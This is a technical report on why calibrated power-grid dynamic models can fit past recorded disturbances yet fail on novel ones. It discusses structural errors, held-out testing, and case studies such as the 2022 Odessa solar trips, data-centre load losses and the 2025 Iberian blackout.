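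The team gave no explanation. The plant's governor may have been in a different operating mode, since the organisers had warned that modes might vary between events. A change of governor mode would mainly affect active power, which is consistent with the small reactive-power errors on events 5 and 7 (0.13 and 0.92) when the true parameters were used. A wrong starting condition or a fault in the data could also be responsible. These explanations are conjecture. Whatever the cause, an engineer who did not know the true parameters might have kept tuning until events 5 and 7 fitted, and so moved the parameters further from their true values.

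The variant without a penalty had a lower error than the other variant in 23 of the 24 comparisons. Its average active-power error was slightly below that of the true parameters, entirely because of events 5 and 7. So even with twelve events, wrong parameters could fit one output better than the true ones.

The better-fitting variant may also have been further from the true parameter values. The slide lists a "delta p" of 16.0 for this variant and 12.2 for the other, but does not define the term. Since the table includes the true parameters, delta p could well be the distance from them. It could instead be the distance from the defaults, which would mean only that the better-fitting variant had moved further from its starting point. Either way, a single parameter accounts for most of the distance, so delta p is a poor guide to how accurate the parameters were as a group.

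Wang, Menon and colleagues do not report leaving any event out of the sequence. The low errors therefore show that one set of parameters could fit most of the twelve events, which is harder than fitting one, but they do not measure how well those parameters would predict a new event.

### Two simulated tests

The 2024 report describes two tests on a small simulated grid with four generators. In both, the researchers tried to recover the parameters of one power plant, whose model has 24. They simulated short circuits on lines in different places, lasting 0.1, 0.15 or 0.2 seconds, for a total of 39 events.

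For the first test, the researchers used a clustering method to group similar recordings and pick a representative of each group. This reduced the 39 events to ten, including some with local oscillations and some with oscillations between the two halves of the grid. They then tuned the five most identifiable parameters on all ten events at once. The simulated curves matched the recordings closely, and four of the five parameters were within about 4 per cent of their true values.

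The fifth was a reactance that affects the angle of the generator's rotor at a given output. Its true value was 1.70, its faulty starting value was 1.80, and calibration moved it to 1.58. It went from 6 per cent too high to 7 per cent too low, even though the match improved. It was probably compensating for other wrong parameters that stayed fixed. According to the report, some of the wrong parameters could not be identified.

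The second test went much better. The researchers gave eight parameters wrong values, between 5 and 25 per cent off, and calibrated them sequentially on twelve events in five random orders. In the best resulting set, all eight parameters were within about 0.1 per cent of their true values. The researchers chose this set by its average response error over the twelve events, which an engineer could also calculate for a real plant. But in two of the five orders, the parameter error did not improve after the first event.

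This is good evidence that varied events can overcome non-unique solutions if the equations are right. In both tests, the calibrator used the same equations that had produced the data. Engineers with a real plant can't assume their equations match it, and adding events doesn't repair a structural error. More events may help reveal one, because no single set of values will fit them all, or the best values will shift from one event to the next. But the software can also hide this conflict by returning a compromise set of values.

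The events were also all of one broad kind. According to the report, the calibrated parameters should remain accurate for new events that resemble the chosen ones, but with a limited library the method "could fail when a characteristically unique event happens". Its authors expect a more diverse library to make such failures less likely, which is reasonable if the new event resembles one that engineers can add to the library beforehand.

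### Keeping the test separate

An IEEE task force described the usual safeguard in *Roles of Dynamic State Estimation in Power System Modeling, Monitoring and Operation* (Zhao, Netto and colleagues, 2020). After estimating the parameters, engineers test the model on other disturbances. If it fails on any of them, they recalibrate and test again until no inconsistencies remain.

Changing a model's parameters after a failed test is a sensible way to improve it, but the event used in that test is then no longer held out. A method in the 2024 report has the same limitation. The engineer fits the model to each of three events separately and keeps the parameter set with the lowest average error over all three. Since all three events influence the choice, a fair estimate of the prediction error requires a fourth event.

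According to Wu (2020) in *Model Parameter Calibration in Power Systems*, using several events reduces the number of possible solutions but does not guarantee the right one. Wu puts the number of disturbances in the western grid at 10 to 15 a year and notes that a plant may change between recordings. Waiting longer gives engineers more recordings, but more of them may predate changes to the plant.

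This can happen quickly at data centres. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes facilities whose protection counted voltage dips and disconnected the load after a certain number. Some owners have since changed the settings so that shorter or shallower dips no longer count. A recording from before the change still accurately shows how the load behaved, but only under the old settings.

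### Familiar and novel test events

Some held-out events are much more demanding tests than others. A short circuit on another line may test almost the same behaviour as the calibration events. Passing such a test shows that the model can predict the response to familiar kinds of disturbance, which is useful because most disturbances are familiar. The large thermal plant whose calibrated model passed checks against dozens of later events is an encouraging example of this. However, a novel contingency may depend on a limit, control mode or device that none of the calibration events involved.

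Engineers can check for some of this in advance by putting the combined information from all their events into the formula for the variance of a prediction, cᵀF⁻¹c. A large variance means that the events do not constrain the prediction well. A small variance is less informative, because the calculation uses the calibrated model to determine which limits the disturbance will reach. If an engineer has fitted model B in the frequency example but model A is true, the calculation for a loss of 0.08 misses the governors' limit. The prediction then appears well determined but is about 0.3 hertz too high.

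Recent studies of machine-learning calibration vary widely in how hard they test their methods. In *Intelligent Identification of Dominant Error-Causing Parameters for Dynamic Simulation Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to identify which of 40 parameters were causing a mismatch. Tuning the ten it chose reduced the voltage error by 85 per cent and the active-power error by 90 per cent, compared with 67 and 78 per cent for a conventional choice of parameters. But all 2,500 training simulations and the final test used the same short circuit, and the researchers leave other disturbances to future work.

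*A Novel Method for Differential-Algebraic Dynamic Model Discovery in Power Systems* (2026) goes further by inferring a generator's equations from a simulated fault at one bus and testing them on a fault at another. The second fault is a three-phase short circuit on the same grid, starting from a steady state. By this report's definition, it is a held-out event of a familiar kind, although the paper calls it "out-of-distribution".

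Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *Identifiability-Guided Composite Load Modeling of AI Data Centers*. They simulated 12,600 scenarios and never put variants of the same disturbance in both the training and the test data, so a model could not do well by recognising near-copies. In a separate experiment, they trained only on dips in which voltage stayed above 0.75 of normal and tested on dips below 0.65.

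They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average. During the dip and recovery, their model scored 0.935 on unseen shallow dips and 0.750 on deep ones. An LSTM, a neural network for sequences, without built-in electrical equations, scored only 0.033 on the deep dips. It still scored 0.744 over the whole simulation, which includes the quiet periods, so a model can have a much better overall score even when it predicts the dip and recovery poorly.

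The built-in physics clearly helped the model extrapolate. But Lin and colleagues gave it the correct equations, motor parameters and protection threshold, so they tested it on a new depth of dip with mechanisms it already included. The test doesn't show how well the model would predict a disturbance involving a protection setting or control mode that its designers had left out.

Their other results show two problems that also occur in conventional calibration. When they trained the model only on the data centre's total power, the total was still accurate and the overall R² fell only slightly, from 0.948 to 0.924, but the model divided the load inside the building wrongly. Its estimate of the share of cooling motors connected directly to the grid fell from 0.54 to 0.19, when the true share was 0.50.

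They also compared their model with PERC1 in 27 simulated faults. In 24 of them, the two models' predicted voltages differed by no more than 3 per cent of normal voltage. In the other three, voltage came close to the level at which protection disconnects the cooling. Their model then restored the full load, while PERC1 restored about 68 per cent, and the predicted voltages differed by up to 33 per cent of normal. The comparison cannot show which model was right, but it shows that good agreement on most events is a poor guide to events near a protection limit.

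Bayesian methods give a range for each parameter instead of a single value, which should make overconfidence easier to spot. Albustami and colleagues used four patterns of sudden load changes in their nine-bus test, and all 21 true values fell within the 95 per cent ranges. Only 12 did after a much shorter run of the same method, so the ranges depend on running it for long enough. They checked the final parameters by simulating the response again and comparing it with the true one. They reported the parameter errors but no test on a different kind of disturbance.

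Most of these results come from simulations, and much less evidence comes from real recordings. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents on data centres and other large computing loads. They found two comparisons of a standard model with measured data-centre events, and both reported that the model with default parameters did not match the measurements. Refitting the model to each event reduced the error, but nobody had tested the refitted model on an event not used in the fitting. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found no case in which engineers had settled on a model of a particular data centre and then, without changing it, successfully tested it against an independent recorded disturbance.

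## Behaviour the model leaves out, and new equipment

In most of the simulated tests so far, researchers fitted a model with the same equations that had produced the data. For a real grid, the model's equations may be incomplete. A model with such a structural error can match every recorded disturbance, either because none triggered the missing behaviour or because tuning the parameters made up for its absence. The error then stays hidden until the model mispredicts a new disturbance.

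### Limits that no recording has reached

Suppose a solar plant disconnects when voltage rises above a threshold τ. The highest voltage in its record is 1.08 times normal, and the plant stayed connected. The recordings then show that τ is above 1.08 and nothing more. A model that trips at 1.10, a model that trips at 1.20 and a model with no trip at all produce identical curves for every recorded event. If the protection works reliably, the likelihood (the probability of the record given a particular threshold) is proportional to

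L(τ) = 0 for τ ≤ 1.08

L(τ) = 1 for τ > 1.08

An engineer who considered 1.10 and 1.20 equally probable beforehand still has no reason to prefer either, and a hundred more recordings that peak at 1.08 would not change that. But if the next disturbance raises voltage to 1.12, the plant disconnects in the model that uses 1.10 and stays connected in the one that uses 1.20.

The engineer can't use the recordings here to tell a wrong threshold (a parameter error) from a missing trip (a structural error), so the setting has to come from the plant or the manufacturer.

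Once one protection has disconnected a plant, the recording doesn't show whether another would have done so a moment later. If the owner then raises the first protection's threshold, the other may still trip the plant in the next disturbance.

### How tuning makes up for a missing mechanism

Let m be the effect of a missing mechanism on the output at all the recorded instants. If the recording determines every tuned parameter, a least-squares search moves them away from their true values by about

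δ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀm

where A is the sensitivity matrix. Any part of m that a combination of A's columns can imitate goes into the parameters and disappears from the mismatch, so the engineer sees only what is left over. Tuning more parameters adds columns, which improves the match whether or not those parameters were wrong. In a new event, with sensitivity matrix A′ and missing effect m′, the prediction is off by about A′δ − m′. This is small only if the same change in the parameters happens to imitate the mechanism again.

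Governors provide an example. Many of them ignore small frequency deviations, within a range called the deadband, to avoid constant adjustment. With a deadband d, the governors in the earlier frequency example respond only to the part of the drop beyond d, so

Δf = (P + Gd) / (G + D)

Suppose the real grid has G = 20, D = 1 and a deadband of 0.03 hertz, but the engineer's model has no deadband. The engineer keeps D at its true value and tunes G until the model matches one event exactly. The tuned G is 8.5 if the event was a loss of 0.01, and 15.9 if it was a loss of 0.05.

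| Lost generation | Real frequency drop | Model tuned on loss of 0.01 | Model tuned on loss of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.052 Hz | 0.052 Hz | 0.030 Hz |
| 0.05 | 0.148 Hz | 0.262 Hz | 0.148 Hz |

The best value of G shifts with the size of the event, which suggests that the model leaves something out. The engineer can't see this shift if all the recorded losses are of similar size.

Deadbands matter on the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronised grid that covers most of the eastern United States and Canada. The grid is so large that frequency often moves by less than 50 millihertz after a generator trips, and a typical deadband is 36 millihertz. Simulations usually ignored the deadband, and frequency in the planning model settled much higher than sensors recorded on the real grid. Engineers switched to a governor model that could represent a deadband, reduced the share of generators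 that respond to frequency, and adjusted inertia, tuning all three together until the simulation agreed with the sensors. In four generator trips from 2013, the tuned model's settled frequency was within 9 millihertz of the measured value.

Adding the deadband corrected the model's structure. The share of responding generators is harder to interpret, because one number covers every reason a governor might not respond. The engineers also gave all governors the same average deadband. The model could therefore predict the whole grid's frequency correctly but be wrong about which power stations support it, which would matter if the grid split apart or the responsive stations closed. The four trips were a limited test of this, since they were all between 921 and 1,182 megawatts.

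A similar exercise in Texas shows how a model with a structural error can pass a test. Engineers simulated a 390-megawatt trip from January 2016 with two tuned models, one of which left out the deadband. In that model the frequency settled 0.005 hertz too high, compared with 0.001 hertz too high in the other. It still passed, because the tolerance was 0.010 hertz and it also met the other three criteria.

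### Model discrepancy

Statisticians call the gap between reality and a model with the right parameters the model discrepancy. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed estimating it along with the parameters. In simplified notation,

recorded output = ρ · M(u, θ) + b(u) + noise

where u describes the conditions, M is the simulated output, ρ is a scaling factor and b is the discrepancy. They represent b as a Gaussian process, a random function that usually takes similar values under similar conditions. Predictions then include the estimated correction, and their error ranges reflect uncertainty about both θ and b.

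The data determine only the sum of the model's output and b. Whatever value of θ the engineer picks, some function b makes up the difference exactly. The method therefore can't recover the true parameters without further assumptions about b, as Li and Xiong (2026) explain in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*.

Leaving b out doesn't solve the problem. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed this in 2014 with a "simple machine", whose model is a straight line, z = βx. *Inverting Imperfect Model* (2015) presents their example with and without a discrepancy term. According to Li and Xiong, Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that ignoring the discrepancy can make estimates biased and overconfident. The estimates become overconfident because the Fisher information grows with more data, so the calculated error range narrows around the wrong value. Adding a discrepancy term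 widens the range, but *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) reports Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan's conclusion that only prior knowledge of the discrepancy's form can reduce the bias.

Extrapolation is harder still because, in the usual version of the method, the estimated correction fades towards zero as conditions move away from the recorded ones. For a contingency unlike the recorded ones, the engineer has only the calibrated model and an error range whose width depends on the size of the model's past errors.

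Li and Xiong propose a remedy that divides the discrepancy into a part that remains even with the true parameters, a part proportional to the error in the parameters, and a remainder. To separate these, the analyst has to state in advance how large the first part is on average in certain regions of the data, with zero as the default. They applied the method to mirrors for the machines that print computer chips, and it accurately predicted the mirrors' response at temperatures far above those in the training data. Extrapolation can work, then, if the assumptions are right. But these assumptions have to come from knowledge of the equipment, and the method also assumes that the main parts of the discrepancy vary smoothly. That may suit a slightly inaccurate motor model, but not a plant that produces full power at 1.09 times normal voltage and none at 1.11.

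### A plant that changed between recordings

A model's structure can also be right at first and later become wrong. Lesieutre (2013), in *Model Re-Validation/Invalidation and Calibration using PMU Disturbance Data*, analysed eight disturbances recorded at one power plant over 14 months, and estimated the model's parameters from the first two. The calibrated model matched the recordings of events 4 to 8 poorly, but matched them well when Lesieutre set the gain of the stabiliser, which damps oscillations, to zero for those events.

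Lesieutre concluded only that the simulations were consistent with the stabiliser operating differently in the later events. Different parameter values can fit the same recording, so other changes at the plant might have had a similar effect. An inspection would be the surest way to find out what had changed. But no single stabiliser gain fitted all eight events, so calibrating on all of them at once might have produced an intermediate gain that was wrong for every event.

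Keeping the recordings in date order avoided this, because the later events served as tests of the model. Anyone who used the model between the change at the plant and the next disturbance was still unprotected, because the model had passed its most recent check but included damping that the plant apparently no longer provided.

### The Odessa disturbance of 2022

The largest recent failures of prediction involve inverter-based resources, whose response to a fault depends mostly on software and protection settings. On 4 June 2022, a failed surge arrester at a power plant near Odessa, Texas, caused a short circuit on the 345-kilovolt network. Relays cleared it normally within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second. The grid should have lost little beyond the faulted equipment, but it lost 2,555 megawatts of generation, including 1,711 from solar plants, according to NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance*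 (2023). Frequency fell to 59.7 hertz, and the response used 2,343 of the 2,442 megawatts of fast reserve available.

The solar plants reduced their output for many reasons, including these:

| Cause | Setting or condition |
|---|---|
| Overcurrent in the inverter | 1.4 to 1.5 times normal, for 0.2 milliseconds |
| Overvoltage at the inverter | 1.25 times normal, for 0.2 milliseconds |
| Phase jump | angle between voltage and current changes by more than 15 degrees within half a second |
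| Imbalance on the direct-current side | difference between positive and negative voltages exceeds a limit |
| Underfrequency on the plant's feeders | 57.5 hertz, with no delay |

An engineer could not have told from recordings of the wider grid that some of these limits were close. The highest voltage PMUs recorded was 1.102 times normal, well below the 1.25 at which inverters tripped, and the lowest local frequency was 58.83 hertz, well above the 57.5 hertz limit. The protections responded to brief, distorted waveforms inside the plants, while PMUs measure a smoothed voltage wave elsewhere on the grid. Protections inside a plant may therefore detect that a limit has been crossed even when PMU recordings stay well within it.

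In a similar disturbance near Odessa in 2021, the largest reduction in solar output came from a protection that trips an inverter when it loses synchronism with the grid. No inverter tripped for that reason in 2022, but some tripped on phase jump, a separate protection. NERC lists "layered inverter protections" in its comparison of the two events. A model that included only the main cause of the first disturbance would have missed much of the second.

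Shattuck, then a NERC engineer, wrote in *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* that no phasor or EMT model of the affected solar plants could reproduce their behaviour. The two kinds of model failed for different reasons.

Phasor models cannot represent several of the causes because they contain neither the instantaneous waveform nor the inverter's direct-current side. Cheng (2024) describes model requirements at ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, and gives phasor simulations a time step of 1 to 4 milliseconds and a maximum bandwidth of 10 hertz. A condition that lasts 0.2 milliseconds can begin and end within one step. ERCOT nevertheless used such simulations to set most of its stability limits on power transfers.

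EMT models take steps of 5 to 50 microseconds, so they can represent these protections if the modeller includes them. Many models left out overcurrent protection, the direct-current side or the relays on the plant's feeders, and others had settings that didn't match the plant's. NERC was slightly less sweeping than Shattuck about EMT models, describing manufacturers' ability to represent the causes in them as mixed. Both EMT and phasor models need correct parameters. EPRI points out that detail alone does not make an EMT model accurate, and that a phasor model is not bad merely because it is simple.

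ERCOT tested the models that owners submitted against its performance requirements, not against the plants themselves. NERC warned that this gave owners an incentive to "curve fit" a model until it passed, even if the real inverters could not physically behave that way. Such a model would predict that the plant stays connected during a fault, as ERCOT requires, whether or not the real plant would.

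### Settings in the plant and settings in the model

Odessa was one of ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based resources unexpectedly reduced output. The reductions totalled nearly 15,000 megawatts, about 10,000 of it between 2020 and 2024, according to a report on the quality of plant models (NERC, 2025). The report lists poor modelling and poor studies as contributing causes. NERC selected disturbances in which plants performed badly, so the total does not show how often plants respond as their models predict.

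The report also includes a more systematic comparison, in which NERC asked plant owners for the settings installed in the field and checked them against the models for 150 plants. Planners use two versions of a plant's model: the file that the owner submits and the version inside the model of the whole interconnected grid. The table shows how often each agreed with the field setting.

| Setting | Owner's model file | Model of the whole grid |
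|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 46% |
| Deadband for low frequency | 42% | 35% |

Most models were therefore right about whether a plant responds to frequency, but more than half were wrong about how strongly or when. The two versions of the same model also matched in only 45 to 70 per cent of cases for the last three settings in the table.

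These percentages don't show how large the differences were, and the field settings could also be wrong. Many owners did not have the information readily available, and some relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants to supply it. Still, when two sources give different values for the same setting, at least one value is wrong, and planners may be using it.

Event playback would catch only some of these errors. A solar plant that is already producing all the power it can from the available sunlight can't raise its output when frequency falls, so its recording would look the same however strongly it was set to respond. Comparing the model file with the inverter's settings would reveal the error without a disturbance.

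### Why a software update can make old evidence inapplicable

After Odessa, manufacturers changed the inverters' firmware, their built-in software. To prevent overcurrent trips, one manufacturer developed an algorithm that changes how the inverter switches during a fault. The manufacturer tested the change with real hardware connected to a simulated grid. NERC noted that the EMT model would need updating too. Another manufacturer's update reorganised the inner controls to correct current faster.

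A software update can replace the function f in dx/dt = f(x, y, θ) with a different function. A recording made before the update constrains the parameters of the old function. A gain that the recording determined accurately may have a different effect in the new software, or may no longer exist.

Some of the evidence remains useful after an update, because the transformers, the cables and the inverter's physical limits stay the same. If the manufacturer can show that the update affects only the response to severe faults, then recordings of small disturbances still support the rest of the model. But this depends on knowing what changed in the code. A playback test after the update may not show whether the whole model is still accurate, because an ordinary frequency dip doesn't activate the new fault controls.

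Updates are also hard to track. Technicians had to install some of them on site, and the manufacturer changed the switching algorithm only at plants whose owners asked. Two plants with the same inverters may therefore run different software. One update was available after disturbances in California in 2021, but the affected Texas plants still lacked it when the 2022 fault occurred. ERCOT requires owners to submit a new model within 30 days of changing settings, so planners can have an outdated model for up to a month. NERC wants planners to study and approve such changes before owners make them.

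### Reproducing an oscillation afterwards

Engineers can often find the missing behaviour once they know that something went wrong. Thant's *Lessons Learned from Reproducing a Voltage Oscillation Event in High-IBR Area* describes a 2026 reconstruction by NERC, in which researchers used an EMT model of a local network with many inverter-based resources to reproduce a voltage oscillation that had occurred there. The researchers found it critical to model the delay before measurements reach a plant's controller and the fact that the controller works in discrete steps instead of continuously.

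Models in the standard library for the western grid usually represent the delay as a first-order lag, which makes the measured value follow the real one gradually. Thant reports that this was inadequate and left blind spots in reliability studies. A simplified calculation shows why such an approximation can fail. Let v be the deviation of voltage from its target and vₘ the measured deviation, and suppose the controller corrects it according to

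dv/dt = −k vₘ

With a true delay of T seconds, vₘ(t) = v(t − T). The deviation dies away only if kT is below π/2, or about 1.57. Above that, voltage oscillates with growing amplitude, because each correction arrives too late. With a first-order lag,

T dvₘ/dt = v − vₘ

and the deviation dies away for every positive k and T. If the true delay is 0.5 seconds and k is 4 per second, kT is 2, so the real voltage becomes unstable while the model predicts that it will settle. No value of T in the lag equation can produce the growing oscillation, which makes this a structural error. Yet for slow changes in voltage the lag and the delay behave almost identically, so recordings of gentle disturbances would hardly distinguish them.

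The NERC researchers knew that an oscillation had occurred, so they could judge each addition to their model by whether it helped reproduce the oscillation. A planner who used the library model before the event would have seen a stable simulation and had no reason to look for missing details. The reconstruction is still useful for prediction, because other plants also have metering delays and discrete controllers. A stronger test would be to stop adjusting the improved model, use it to predict the conditions under which another plant will start to oscillate, and compare the prediction with what happens.

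### Data centres that count voltage dips

Load can also behave unexpectedly. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the Eastern Interconnection, in an area with many data centres. Automatic equipment at both ends of the line tried three times to reconnect it. Because the fault was permanent, the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, each time for no more than 66 milliseconds. Relays cleared every short circuit correctly, but the grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that grid operators had not anticipated this loss.

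The data centres had moved to their own backup power. Many have batteries that take over briefly during a dip and return the load to the grid once voltage recovers. But some also count dips, and typically, if three occur within a minute, the facility switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and stayed off for hours.

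A model whose response depends only on the present dip can't reproduce this, because the third dip was much like the first two. It needs an additional state that counts the dips. An engineer could calibrate a model to any number of isolated faults without seeing a reason to add that state, because the load would return after each one.

Bauer (2025) listed an exact understanding of how every facility responds as one of NERC's next needs. Similar events have continued. In February 2025, about 1,500 megawatts of load in Virginia transferred to backup power, and NERC's *Incident Review Posted* (2026) describes load reductions at cryptocurrency mines during faults that relays cleared normally.

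The largest event so far came on 22 July 2026, again after a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. PJM reports that total load on its grid fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts. In *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) of PJM gives the likely cause as the way the facilities respond to abnormal voltage. The data centres left in two waves. The first removed 2,970 megawatts, and with less power flowing, voltage rose. The high voltage then caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. (The two waves add up to slightly more than the overall drop of about 3,800.)

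NERC's review of the 2024 event describes no such second wave, although voltage rose to 1.07 times normal during that event. Engineers could therefore have learned little from the 2024 recordings about the high-voltage settings that mattered in 2026. Adding a dip counter to the load model would not have been enough, because engineers also needed those settings and a simulation in which the loss of some data centres could raise the voltage at others. Event playback omits this effect because it takes voltage from the recording.

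Regulators are now trying to make the load more predictable. In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert about large computing loads (Construction Owners, *NERC Issues Rare Level 3 Alert Over Data Center Load Risks*, 2026). In July the federal regulator ordered NERC to write enforceable standards, and in November NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). PJM does not expect NERC to specify before 2027 which voltage and frequency disturbances data centres must ride through. Texas has already adopted ride-through rules, and a draft NERC paper recommends them as a baseline for the rest of the continent (Henry, *Large Load Risk*, 2026).

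If owners comply with a rule of this kind, planners can assume that a facility stays connected within the permitted range without knowing what software it uses. But someone has to check that owners comply. After a 2016 disturbance in California, NERC repeatedly advised solar plants against tripping on instantaneous frequency, and a trip of that kind still occurred at Odessa six years later.

### Wrong data and behaviour nobody modelled

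Better records would correct many of the errors in this section. During the Odessa disturbance, a conventional power station more than 450 miles away lost 309 megawatts. Workers had left its voltage regulator in manual mode during an upgrade in 2020, and the plant's control system gave operators wrong information about the regulator. One solar plant had ride-through disabled in all its inverters. An inspection could have found either problem before the fault. Inspections could also have found many of the mismatched frequency settings in NERC's survey.

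Record-keeping would have helped less with the inverter protections. The manufacturers knew about them, but the models that reached planners often did not include them. A planner would have needed the manufacturer to supply a more complete model or confirm that the existing one matched the equipment.

The data centre loss of 2024 was harder to foresee. The utility knew how its line would try to reconnect, and the data centres' owners knew that their equipment counted voltage dips, but the failure came from the combination of the two. A simulation could have revealed it only if it included both the counters and repeated reconnection attempts.

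Sometimes even an investigation after the event does not identify what the model lacked. NERC lists the cause as unknown for several solar plants that tripped at Odessa, partly because newer entries had overwritten the inverters' logs. Most of these plants had older inverters from a manufacturer that had since gone out of business.

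## New operating conditions and combined failures

Even with better records and fuller models, the grid may be running in a way that no recording covers, and several failures may happen together. Both happened in Spain on 28 April 2025. The mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed less than half a minute after the first large group of power plants tripped.

### Operating regimes

An operating regime is a range of conditions in which the same factors dominate the grid's response to a disturbance. It depends on whether spinning generators or inverters supply most of the power, how much power customers draw, and how much more reactive power the connected equipment could absorb or supply within seconds to control voltage.

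Load matters because of how long lines behave. A line produces reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage V and consumes it in proportion to the square of its current I:

Q = BV² − XI²

B and X are fixed properties of the line. The same line pulls voltage down when the current is large, because it consumes more reactive power than it produces, and pushes voltage up when the current is small.

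A change of regime can turn a negligible model error into a decisive one. In an invented example, a plant that absorbs 180 megavars of reactive power trips on a 400-kilovolt grid. Without that absorption, voltage rises by about

ΔV = 180 / (S + nK)

where S is the network's own resistance to voltage changes, n is the number of generators that control voltage, and K is how much each of them absorbs per kilovolt of rise. S is 10 megavars per kilovolt. The real K is 4, but the model uses 5. A second plant, which also absorbs 180 megavars, has a relay that disconnects it if voltage rises by 9.5 kilovolts.

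| | 20 generators control voltage | 2 generators control voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the model | 1.6 kV | 9.0 kV |
| Real rise after the first trip | 2.0 kV | 10.0 kV |
| Second plant in the model | stays connected | stays connected |
| Second plant in reality | stays connected | trips |
| Final real rise | 2.0 kV | 20.0 kV |

With 20 generators, the model is wrong by 0.4 kilovolts, about a thousandth of the grid's voltage, and ordinary fluctuations would hide the error in any single recording. With two generators, the model's first prediction is 10 per cent too low, a smaller relative error than the 18 per cent with 20 generators. But only the real voltage crosses the relay's threshold, so the final error is 11 kilovolts.

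### Voltage control in Spain before the blackout

Conditions in Spain one sunny spring morning in 2025 resembled those in the right-hand column. Demand was low, solar plants supplied much of the power, and few large spinning generators were running. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), prepared for the utilities Iberdrola and Endesa, finds that fewer voltage-controlling generators were scheduled that day than on any other day that year. In the centre and south of the country, only these generators could respond quickly and automatically to abnormal voltage.

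Spanish rules had most wind and solar plants operate at a fixed power factor, which keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to active power. These plants absorbed reactive power but did not adjust the amount in response to voltage. If their output fell, they absorbed less and voltage rose. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that at a power factor of 0.98 the ratio is about 0.2, so a 500-megawatt drop in output removes about 100 megavars of absorption.

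The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, could also connect shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. It switched them by hand, and each was either fully on or fully off.

Spain also had little margin for error. It allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, only 5 below the 440 that generators had to tolerate for an hour. Portugal's limit was 420 kilovolts.

### From oscillation to overvoltage

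ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. The panel's media briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), is the source for the times and megawatts of the main trips below. The operator's account, Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), is the source for the oscillations and the time of collapse.

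| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Power and voltage oscillate at 0.6 hertz for nearly five minutes |
| 12:19 | A second oscillation begins, mainly at 0.2 hertz |
| 12:32 | Renewable output falls and voltage climbs quickly |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW trips in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
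| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses |

Red Eléctrica traced the 0.6-hertz oscillation to a solar plant in Badajoz, where a control fault probably caused it. The 0.2-hertz oscillation was a known pattern in which the edges of the European grid swing against its centre. Operators responded with an agreed procedure, connecting more lines, reducing exports and switching the direct-current link with France to constant power.

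The procedure damped the oscillations, but it also raised voltage. The extra lines produced reactive power, and lower exports left lines more lightly loaded. The reduction in output came mostly from solar plants in the south, which then absorbed less reactive power. Operators had also disconnected reactors because the oscillations had lowered voltage. They began reconnecting them at 12:22, but at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service.

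Part of this procedure came from the analysis of a disturbance in December 2016, when an oscillation separated parts of the European grid. That analysis led to the new operating mode for the French link. The mode was a sound response to oscillations, but using it when the grid had little voltage control moved the grid closer to a different kind of failure.

The Granada plants were absorbing 165 megavars when they tripped. Voltage at the nearby transmission substation rose from about 418 to 424 kilovolts. Each later trip removed more absorption and raised the voltage at other plants, whose relays then disconnected them.

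The last automatic defence was load shedding, which helps if the only problem is a shortage of power. Here, disconnecting customers further reduced the load on the lines, and Red Eléctrica reports that this spread the voltage problem into the north. The transmission-level scheme worked as designed, but its designers had not planned for a shortage of generation caused by excessive voltage.

### What engineers had studied beforehand

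Each day Red Eléctrica calculated how many conventional generators it needed for voltage control, given the expected demand, exports and available plants. According to a Red Eléctrica press release (2025), these calculations assumed that every generator would meet its obligations. In the invented example, this would mean taking K from the rulebook.

EPRI explains that a generator satisfied the voltage-control requirement if 75 per cent of its five-minute values in each hour complied. It could therefore miss the target for 15 minutes an hour and still pass, which is longer than the final rise in voltage, which took less than two minutes. The ENTSO-E panel adds that the rules did not specify how quickly a generator had to respond and set no penalty for falling short.

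One generator that Red Eléctrica had scheduled became unavailable the night before, and nobody replaced it. By late morning the grid was also changing too quickly to study easily. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. Control rooms typically rerun their security simulations every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can make the results out of date before the next run. EPRI could not find out which of these simulation tools Red Eléctrica's control room had or how they performed.

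Even an up-to-date simulation might have missed the danger. Albustami and Taha point out that standard real-time contingency analysis calculates the flows and transmission voltages the grid would settle at after each possible failure. It does not check the overvoltage relays inside plants, through which the Spanish cascade spread. A full dynamic simulation can include these relays if someone has supplied their settings.

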